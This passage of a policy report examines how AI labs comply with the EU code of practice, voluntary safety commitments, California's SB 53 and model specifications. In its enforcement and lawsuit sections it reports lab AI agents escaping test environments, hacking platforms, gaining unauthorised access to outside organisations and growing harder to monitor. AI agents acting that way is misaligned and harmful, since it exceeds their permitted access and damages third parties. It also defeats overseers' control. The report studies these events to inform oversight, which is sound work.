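The code made it easier for companies to show that they were obeying a law that already bound them. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, officials would focus on checking whether signatories followed the code. Other companies would have to design their own methods and persuade the Commission that these were good enough. But according to the code's text, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

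Signatories also expected gentler treatment. The Commission said that in the first year it would regard signatories that did not fully comply as acting in good faith. *EU Publishes Final Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a briefing by the law firm William Fry, warned that this could create a "two-tier" system in which companies that had not signed faced immediate legal risk.

The promise was worth less than it seemed because the Commission could not fine companies outside the code during the first year either. The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would not have full powers to investigate for another year. Longer-term benefits may have mattered more. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* notes that the Commission must consider a company's commitments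 under the code when it sets a fine.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million. A lab with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, and even a modest reduction would be worth far more than the cost of attending workshops.

Companies also had a reputational reason to sign. The European Commission promised signatories "increased trust" from officials and others, and it published their names. A lab that sells to banks or governments might not want to be missing from a list that includes its competitors.

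Companies also had reasons not to sign. Signatories make specific promises that officials can check, while a company that stays out may hope that enforcement starts with those that signed. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* describes this calculation and warns that it could put signatories at a disadvantage. But if the code failed, the AI Act allowed the Commission to impose common rules instead, and a lab could reasonably prefer a code it had influenced to rules that officials might write without it.

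Selection effects may account for some of the remaining support, since companies can easily accept and keep commitments that match what they already do. For example, signatories to the copyright chapter commit to respecting robots.txt, which most of the large companies' training crawlers appear to do anyway.

None of these explanations rules out an effect of consultation. If officials had written the code alone, it might have contained more unworkable requirements and attracted fewer signatures. But every company faced the same drafting process and the same law, so there is no comparable group that received an imposed code. Companies' different choices can therefore show that consultation was not sufficient, but not whether it helped.

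### What signatories have done since signing

No public assessment appears to show how well each signatory has followed the code. The AI Act encouraged the drafters to include performance indicators, but the final code has none. MediaLaws reports that the Commission accepted the omission because companies were at an early stage and had different capacities. As a result, outsiders have no agreed way to measure compliance.

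Much of the information is also confidential. Signatories give documents about their models to the AI Office and to businesses that use the models, but they have more discretion over what they tell the public. Partnership on AI asked for clearer guidance on when companies should release summaries of their safety plans and model reports. In November 2026, campaigners, politicians and researchers complained in an open letter that the most demanding duties rested on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to check claims about test results and computing power for itself, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The EU may lack the staff to do so, because only 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

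Summaries of training data are easier to check because the law requires companies to publish them. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission has sought more transparency from companies that had not published them. A missing summary is not always a breach, since EUbusiness notes that companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

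A series of accidents in 2026 is the best evidence of what labs do when a rule becomes inconvenient. The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. As signatories of the code, OpenAI and Anthropic had also promised to report cyber incidents, reassess their risks after serious ones and add safeguards if the risks became unacceptable.

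Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (18 September 2026) lets readers compare how OpenAI handled three incidents involving its AI agents.

| Incident | What happened | Did OpenAI send the AI Office a formal report? |
|---|---|---|
| RubyGems, May 2026 | Agents used a public registry of software to reach the internet | No |
| German-language website | Agents turned the site into a makeshift message board | No |
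| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Agents escaped a test environment and hacked a platform for sharing AI models | Yes |

Independent researchers revealed the RubyGems incident in September. They alleged that OpenAI's agents had tried to exploit a security flaw, but OpenAI said it could not confirm this. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026) reports that in May the registry stopped accepting new accounts for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files. OpenAI said its agents had only carried out harmless tasks and gathered public information.

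OpenAI may not have known about the incident at the time, but it had confirmed its agents' involvement by 12 September. The Commission had still received no formal report when Euractiv published its article on 18 September. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may read the duty to report "serious" incidents narrowly, and adds that the law does not make clear how serious an incident has to be. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was serious enough to fall under the duty, but that future incidents may not be.

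OpenAI's one report to the AI Office does not prove that the company felt a duty to obey. OpenAI also disclosed the hack publicly, so telling the AI Office revealed little. The Commission could not yet impose fines when the hack took place, but it would gain that power within weeks. Outside pressure seems to have mattered in September. Within days of the RubyGems revelations, OpenAI described further cases of unexpected behaviour by its models and announced an internal system for reporting such cases faster.

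Other labs had similar accidents. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. Google said in September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies. Both labs had signed the code. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) also links models from Meta, which had not signed, to the hacking incidents of that summer.

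These cases can't show whether signatories are safer than other companies. There are too few cases, and a lab that thoroughly investigates its own agents and publishes the results will appear less safe than one that doesn't investigate. An accident also isn't necessarily a breach of the code, which commits signatories to managing risks and responding to incidents. A company might do both and still have an accident.

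### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. According to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the Commission can now demand documents, get access to models for testing, order companies to reduce risks, and impose fines. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU or have it withdrawn. Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that a company can be fined just for refusing to provide information.

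The procedure for using these powers includes many of the features that Tyler associates with fairness. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives a company facing a fine at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings and lets it see the documents they cite, apart from confidential passages. When the Commission appoints outside experts to test a model, it must consider their recent contracts with AI companies, and the developer can raise concerns about their independence. If the Commission finds an apparent breach and a risk of serious damage, it can also act urgently before it opens a case, for example by keeping a model off the market.

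In late August the Commission sent its first requests for information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The questions were mostly about safety and copyright. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) explains that such requests can lead to a formal investigation but do not start one.

The Commission did not send a request to every developer. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said it had already been in close dialogue with some of them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). Relying on dialogue saves work, and regular contact may encourage compliance. But a company that receives a formal request may see the enforcement as inconsistent if the Commission only talked to its competitor.

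OpenAI and Anthropic had both voluntarily handed over documents about their incidents. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as relayed in Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026). Uuk describes later questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the labs had changed in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

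The main legal dispute is whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, and the agents escaped during tests inside the labs, so some lawyers conclude that the Commission has no authority over the tests. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act works like a law on products, with rules that depend on when a company puts something on the market. But the Commission says the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run.

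Consultation on the code could not have settled this question, because a voluntary code can't change the scope of the law behind it. A lab could sign in good faith, believe it is complying and still disagree with the regulator about its most dangerous work. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggested to Soares that regulators examine whether companies have kept their promises under the code. This could reveal weak safeguards even if the legal argument continues, but the Act doesn't list a broken promise as grounds for a fine.

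On 4 December 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing to open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic that month, although the decision could slip to January. People familiar with the plans said the incidents might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Two days later, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission would confirm only that it was still assessing the companies' replies.

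## Do AI companies keep the safety commitments they agreed with governments?

Several of the labs that signed the EU code had already promised governments that they would develop AI safely. Governments negotiated most of those promises with the companies, with little public input and no penalty for breaking them. In 2025 California passed a law that instead holds each large lab to a safety plan the lab writes itself. If open rulemaking improves compliance, labs should more often keep promises made through more open processes.

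### The White House commitments

In July 2023 the White House announced eight voluntary safety commitments by seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. Officials agreed on the text with the companies and consulted 20 other governments, but did not publish a draft for comment. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

The companies' promises included testing their models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, and protecting their model weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy a model. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked whether each of the 16 companies had kept its commitments. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no criteria and searched for evidence in documents that the companies had published by the end of 2024.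 Two researchers separately scored each company on each criterion. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (76%), and the whole team settled the rest.

The average company met 53% of the criteria. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Results varied widely between criteria:

| Criterion | Companies that met it, out of 16 |
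|---|---|
| Reports what its models can do | 16 |
| Shares information with other companies | 9 |
| Belongs to a forum that shares information about risks | 7 |
| Shares non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Tests for every type of risk that the commitment lists | 2 |
| Has a programme to detect threats from its own staff | 1 |
| Helps the public understand AI's abilities and limits | 0 |

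The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the best three (OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft) met only two of the three criteria. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only 17% fits their other figures, because the five companies that scored above zero got at most 66.7% each, which limits the average to about 21%. The next lowest average was 34%, for paying outsiders to report flaws.

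These scores count only what companies disclosed. A company that protects its model weights well but keeps the details secret from potential thieves would score zero, and only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. High scores can also be misleading. Companies averaged 92% for labelling AI-generated audio and images, but half of them made no models that produce either. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

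The scores also don't show that the commitments changed what the companies did. Every company described its models' capabilities, for example, but would probably have done so anyway to attract customers.

The seven companies that signed first scored 69% on average, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September. The first seven had more opportunity to shape the text, which could have made them more likely to comply. But one of them, Inflection, scored only 37%. The other six belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for developers of advanced AI, and had the six highest scores overall. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the early signatories' businesses better. Some signatories hardly develop models, so a promise to protect model weights made little sense for them. With wider consultation, this mismatch might have been noticed earlier.

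### The Seoul commitments

At a summit that Britain and South Korea hosted in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made more specific promises, and four others joined later. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) summarises them. Each company must decide what level of risk would be intolerable and plan what to do if a model reaches it. It also promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it can't reduce the risk enough.

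The companies also agreed to publish safety frameworks setting out these plans before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Twelve of the 20 had published one by the end of March 2025. In November 2025, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* still counted eight that had not, including all three Chinese signatories. One of the twelve, xAI, had released only a draft in time for the summit. It promised a final version within three months but took about six.

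The summit did not cause all of this compliance. Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks in 2023, and Google published one a few days before the Seoul meeting. For these three labs, the commitment mostly confirmed what they were already doing. It may have had more influence on companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, which published theirs shortly before the Paris deadline. Companies kept working on their frameworks afterwards, and 12 published or updated one during 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

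Publishing a framework is only the reporting stage of compliance. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared the 12 frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The frameworks scored between 8% and 35% on 65 criteria, which covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and who is responsible for doing so. The researchers accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Their more serious criticism is that many commitments are too vague to tell whether a company has kept them.

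Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but did not publish a safety report on it until about three weeks later. That August, 60 British politicians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google had called the March version experimental and said it was honouring its commitments. The Seoul commitments included transparency but set no deadline for reports on individual models, so both interpretations were defensible.

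### Testing agreements with safety institutes

A safety institute gets better evidence from testing a model itself than from a company's own report. At the Bletchley Park summit in Britain in November 2023, several labs agreed in principle to let governments test their models before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given the British institute anything close to early access. The labs had not agreed on a procedure or a timetable, so it is hard to say whether they broke a promise by delaying.

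The American arrangements were more formal. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US institute in August 2024. According to Wang and colleagues, these gave the institute direct access to the companies' models to assess their risks. No other White House signatory had such an agreement by the end of that year, so only two companies in the study met the criterion on sharing information with the government.

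Both labs did provide access in late 2024, when the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published a report on each. The British institute has also published results without naming the models, including in a December 2025 report based on tests of more than 30 systems. Leaving out the names may make labs more willing to cooperate, but it prevents readers from checking whether a particular lab fixed a problem. No public register appears to list every major model and whether an institute tested it before release, so outsiders can't count the lapses.

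In one case, testing clearly changed what a lab did. In 2025 the US institute found a way to take control of computers that OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent was using, and OpenAI said it fixed the flaw within one business day. But OpenAI had its own reasons to fix the flaw, since hackers could use it against its customers. A lab's response to a test result that justified delaying a product would be better evidence of whether labs listen to the institutes, because a delay would cost the lab money.

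The US institute also sought public comment on a draft guide to preventing the misuse of advanced models. It published the first draft in July 2024 and a revised draft in January 2025. No published study appears to have measured whether the consultation led labs to follow the guidance more closely.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 turned the safety framework from a voluntary promise into a legal duty. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and asked a group of experts for recommendations. The following July, Senator Scott Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that SB 53 would draw on the group's work. Like other Californian bills, it went through public hearings, and Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by companies weakened it.

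The law took effect in January 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, describes its main requirements for AI companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million:

- They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone to make biological weapons or escaping human control.
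- They must describe how they protect their models from theft and tampering.
- They must generally report an incident to the state within 15 days if unauthorised access or loss of control causes injury or damage, and within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Companies must also follow their own frameworks and may not make misleading statements about whether they do. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the law covers.

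*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasons for this design. Labs hold much of the technical expertise, so the law lets them choose their own safety practices and gives the state ways to check their claims. The resulting evidence can inform later rules. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws.

Each lab decides most of what its own safety framework requires, while no participant had that much control over the EU code. If people follow rules better when they control the content, labs should follow their own frameworks closely. However, the policy staff who write a framework may not be the people who decide when to release a model.

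### Alleged breaches of SB 53

The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by ignoring its own safety documents.

The first accusation, in February 2026, concerned a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI could not rule out that the model had "High" cybersecurity capability, so as a precaution it treated the model as its first at that level. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the company's framework requires extra safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards.

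OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this model could not do. It conceded that the wording of the framework, which it had written itself, was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test of that ability. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release.

The second accusation is easier to check. In May 2026 OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, in which it promised to give every new model a separate risk tier, from one to three, for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no such tiers in the company's safety reports for its next three major releases: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6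 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September.

OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It had assessed the models under an older internal framework, which it called the foundation of its approach to serious risks. But the Midas Project points out that the older framework includes no assessment of loss of control, the danger OpenAI's escaped agents had brought to public attention that summer.

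California does not appear to have announced any penalty under SB 53 for these releases, and a watchdog's accusation is not a legal finding. In February, the attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. If the accusations are correct, they show that a written rule does not guarantee compliance. The maximum penalty for three missing assessments would be $3 million if a court counted each release as one violation.

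The law's reporting duty also turned out to be narrow. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that, according to the state, the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face did not meet the threshold for a report. A lab can therefore lose control of its agents without having to report it under this law.

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to go further and require monitoring and stronger cybersecurity while companies are still training and evaluating their models. It had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. It may have changed its mind after seeing what its models could do. But it had also already paid for new safeguards, which it said had caused "great cost and delays", and a stricter law would make its competitors pay for them too. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that both explanations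 could be true.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older, general laws, the Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance law, but not SB 53. SB 53 could still play a part in the case, because the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" business practices, which allows the state to rely on breaches of other laws.

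California's complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, ignored signs that its agents had escaped and failed to follow its internal policies. It also accuses the company of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these.

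OpenAI said California's lawsuit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It said it had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general. In Tyler's terms, the company is complaining about a lack of neutrality.

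The state wants a court to order changes, take any profits from the alleged violations and penalise each of the two OpenAI organisations it is suing $2,500 per violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If each organisation had committed 200 violations, the penalties would total $1 million, the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The total would depend heavily on how the court counted violations, and the ordered changes could cost OpenAI more than the penalties.

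If the state wins, companies will learn that general laws against deception can make their public safety promises enforceable, even where no AI law does. This could lead labs to keep their promises more carefully, or to make vaguer ones.

California may also stop letting labs choose their own standards. Two days after the lawsuit, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommended that the state set minimum standards, require independent testing and gain the power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency. The state's Government Operations Agency developed the proposals with the emergency services office and four outside experts, three of them professors. Labs would lose much of their control over the rules, but outsiders could more easily compare how well labs complied.

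### The Paris Call

Governments also continue to seek voluntary promises. On 9 November 2026, France published the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* lists the signatories as six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society organisations. The companies include Anthropic, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

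The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration, which remains open to new signatories. Google did not sign even though it had accepted the White House commitments, the Seoul commitments and the EU code.

The AI companies that signed Macron's Paris Call promised mechanisms for shutting down AI systems, outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, criticized the declaration as too weak. It contains no deadlines and no common limits on risk. A lab could therefore sign without changing its plans, and researchers would struggle to show later that it had broken its promises.

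### Comparing the commitments

| Commitment or law | Who took part | How open the process was | Sanction | Evidence on compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Companies, the White House and 20 other governments | Closed, with no public draft | None | Companies showed public evidence of meeting 53% of criteria on average |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Companies and governments | Closed, with no public draft | None | 12 of 20 companies had published frameworks by November 2025, many of them vague |
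| Testing agreements with institutes, from 2023 | Each lab and the institute | Closed | None | Institutes tested some models before release, but there is no full public record |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Nearly 1,000 participants, with separate workshops for AI companies | Fairly open, with public drafts and rounds of comments | Fines under the AI Act since August 2026, though not for breaking the code itself | Most large Western labs signed, but outsiders can see little of their conduct |
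| SB 53, 2025 | Experts, legislators, companies and campaigners | Fairly open, with public hearings, but each lab writes its own framework | Up to $1 million per violation | A watchdog alleges several breaches by OpenAI, which denies them |
| Paris Call, 2026 | Governments, companies and a few civil society groups | No public consultation known | None | Too early to tell |

Even with better evidence on compliance, this comparison could not isolate the effect of openness, because the EU code and SB 53 had the most open processes and are also the only two backed by legal penalties. Labs might keep these commitments better than the others because they fear fines, or worse because lawmakers asked more of them.

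The commitments also cover different companies. OpenAI and Anthropic signed every voluntary commitment in the table. Meta accepted the White House and Seoul commitments but has signed neither the EU code nor the Paris Call. SB 53 applies to large labs whether or not they agree with it. Differences in average compliance across these commitments would therefore partly reflect differences between the companies, some of which have large safety teams while others barely develop models.

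A lab that publishes a safety framework may be keeping a promise it made in Seoul, preparing for EU enforcement and obeying SB 53 all at once. OpenAI says its Frontier Governance Framework explains how its practices meet specific regulatory requirements, so the law probably prompted that document. Most frameworks don't indicate what prompted them.

OpenAI scored highest on the White House commitments, yet the Midas Project has repeatedly accused it of breaking SB 53. OpenAI's behaviour may have worsened after 2024, but the two assessments also use different methods. Wang and colleagues gave companies credit for publishing documents, while the Midas Project compares such documents with what the company did. A lab that publishes detailed promises can therefore earn a high score under the first method and face more accusations under the second.

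## What has public input into AI model rules changed?

A lab's model specification, unlike its safety framework, sets out which requests its models should refuse, whose instructions come first, and how to handle subjects such as politics and suicide. Since 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have each asked the public how AI models should behave. The answers have changed a few rules, but no published test appears to show that public input makes anyone follow a rule better.

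### What a model specification governs

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules, which apply whatever anyone asks, from defaults, which apply only until a user or business customer asks for something different. Under the hard rules, a model should always refuse to help build a bomb. By default, it should avoid insulting people, but it should usually comply if a user asks for a roast. OpenAI wrote the Model Spec mainly for people to read and debate. Separate usage policies cover what people may do with the models.

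Following a specification can mean three things:

- The company trains its models to behave as the document describes.
- The models do behave that way.
- Users respect the limits, and do not keep rewording a request that a model has refused.

Tyler's theory could apply to the company's staff and users, because they decide whether to obey. It can't explain a model's behaviour in the same way, because training on the same wording would produce the same model whether the public or an executive proposed it. Public input can therefore affect a model only by changing the text or by making staff more willing to train the model to follow it.

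A company that trains in good faith may still get a model that doesn't follow its rules. OpenAI often writes rules for behaviour it expects to achieve within about three months, so its current models may not follow them yet. Training can also teach a model something unintended, and it can't cover every situation users create.

### Anthropic's public constitution

In 2023 Anthropic ran an experiment with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public participation in technology. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment. The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region, leaving out people who knew nothing about generative AI. Participants voted on possible rules for a chatbot, such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things", and could propose their own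 after 30 votes. They proposed 1,127 rules and cast 38,252 votes.

The researchers removed duplicate, offensive and irrelevant proposals, which left 275. They then used software to sort participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, and scored each rule as follows:

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

Suppose group A is twice as large as group B, and 99% of A but only 50% of B support a rule. About 83% of all participants support it, but its score is only 0.99 × 0.50 ≈ 0.50. The cut-off was 0.723, so the rule would fail.

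*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the experiment as promising but the process as a kind of majority rule. The scoring partly answers this objection, since neither group could outvote the other, but the scoring protects only groups that differ in how they vote. People with a rare disability, for example, would probably fall into both groups and could be outvoted in each.

The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their rules. One used the public's rules and the other used Anthropic's existing constitution. About half of the ideas appeared in both, but the public put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility. *Collective Constitutional AI* gives these results:

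| Measure | Model with the public's rules | Model with Anthropic's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on a language and knowledge test | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| Correct answers on a maths test | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, according to human raters | 6 points | 8 points |
| Harmlessness, according to human raters | 0 points | 22 points |
| Social bias | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |

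The raters' points are Elo scores, and the 22-point gap was barely statistically significant. Under the usual Elo formula, a gap of that size means raters preferred Anthropic's version in about 53% of comparisons.

The lower bias shows that different rules can produce a different model, but not that the model followed the public's rules. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure this directly. *C3AI* (2025) later found that models trained on a constitution followed rules about what to avoid better than rules about what to do. More than half of the public's rules were about what to do, so those rules may have been harder to train into a model.

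In March 2024 Anthropic said it had added one principle from the public's constitution, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for its Claude 3 models. It did not adopt that constitution as a whole.

### OpenAI's grants and surveys

OpenAI's first public input exercises committed it to very little. In June 2023, 1,000 Americans proposed and ranked ways to complete a sentence about making AI safe for the public, and OpenAI had agreed only to consider the results and respond to them. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization*, participants wanted regulation and cared more about good governance than about specific risks.

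The same year, OpenAI's Democratic Inputs programme gave ten teams $100,000 each to develop ways for the public to help set rules for AI. OpenAI said in advance that it did not intend the results to be binding. The grants produced consultation methods for a new OpenAI team to build on, but did not directly change any rules. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says that later pilot studies with about 1,000 people led to some changes to the Model Spec.

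OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a larger effort to turn public opinion into rules. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States, and all could read English. Without reading the Model Spec, each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 requests on sensitive subjects and explained the rankings. An AI model then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, so that OpenAI could see where people disagreed with the Spec.

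People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. This is weaker support for the Model Spec than it sounds, because OpenAI chose the requests and the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced its rankings. If OpenAI compared answers two at a time, random rankings would have matched people's rankings about 50% of the time.

Most disagreements concerned politics, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI turned some of them into proposals, which its staff reviewed. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) lists what happened to three of them:

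| What participants favoured | OpenAI's decision | OpenAI's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience | Changed the text to say that models may write it, whichever politician or party it concerns | The old wording was unclear |
| More political content tailored to particular people | Did not adopt it | It could enable political targeting of individuals on a large scale |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Postponed it | It needed more research and safeguards |

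OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final wording matched what they wanted. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) notes that the company kept the final decision.

After the proposal on erotica, OpenAI said in October 2025 that it would allow erotica for adults, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the decision against critics, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*. Five months later the company shelved the plan indefinitely after objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026).

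The objectors may have been right. OpenAI had pointed out that survey participants judged erotica without considering children's safety or the risk that users would become emotionally dependent. But the survey gave participants no way to defend their preference once people with more influence opposed it.

In March 2026 OpenAI said it was still investing in this kind of public input. The latest results it has published appear to be from the 2025 survey.

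### Meta's forum and Anthropic's 2026 constitution

In October 2023 Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a Community Forum on generative AI. More than 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States read background material, discussed it in small groups and questioned experts. The questions put to them included how human-like a chatbot should be and whether it should draw on past conversations. Participants largely accepted human-like chatbots and the use of past conversations, provided companies kept users informed.

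Participants in the Meta forum had more chance to hear each other's arguments than those in the OpenAI survey, who ranked answers on their own. The forum was only advisory. Stanford measured how participants' opinions changed during it, but not whether Meta's chatbots or their users later behaved differently.

Anthropic consulted a narrower group on its current constitution. The 84-page document, announced in January 2026, is meant to give Claude good judgement instead of a list of rules (Sibarium, 2026, *'I Don't Think Morality Is Objective'*). Its writers were Anthropic employees, including Joe Carlsmith, who discussed such documents at Yale Law School that March (Carlsmith, 2026, *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*). Anthropic said it had asked outside experts for comments and collected comments from earlier Claude models.

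Experts may notice problems that a quick vote would miss. The new document would also be hard to write by vote because a model is meant to weigh its many considerations together, whereas the 2023 exercise collected separate rules and left the model to handle conflicts between them. But a few chosen experts can't replace a representative sample of users.

### Tests of models against their specifications

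In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) of OpenAI tested how well the company's models follow its Model Spec, using 596 short conversations that covered all its rules on text. An OpenAI model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded each answer five times from 1 to 7, and an answer complied if its median grade was 6 or 7. By this measure, GPT-4o followed the rules 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%.

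With 596 conversations, each figure has a margin of error of roughly three points, so the improvement on GPT-4o is too large to be chance, but the gap between 87% and 89% could be. The model that graded the answers also scored highest, and it may have favoured answers like its own. Older models had trained on earlier versions of the rules, and none of the conversations included an attempt to trick a model.

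Outside researchers have used harder tests. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, tested eight models on 397 rules from several sources, including OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. They asked four questions about each rule, ranging from a simple request to an attempt to pressure the model into breaking it.

GPT-4o failed 70.7% of the hard rules that applied to it in OpenAI's document, while two Claude models failed 0% and 9.1% of the hard rules that applied to them in Anthropic's document. GPT-4o's result looks much worse than its score on OpenAI's own test, but that test covered the whole document and used only everyday requests. The Claude figures may rest on few rules, since one failure out of 11 would give 9.1%.

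A Claude model graded the answers and could have favoured the other Claude models. When models from two other companies regraded the answers, the ranking stayed the same but one model's overall score moved by as much as 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the ranking is more reliable than the scores.

Rhodes and Singer also checked whether models followed their own developer's specification better than the other company's. After accounting for how hard each document was to follow, they found no clear advantage. Training on a specification may have little effect beyond general good behaviour. Alternatively, because the two companies want many of the same things, training on one document may also teach a model to follow much of the other.

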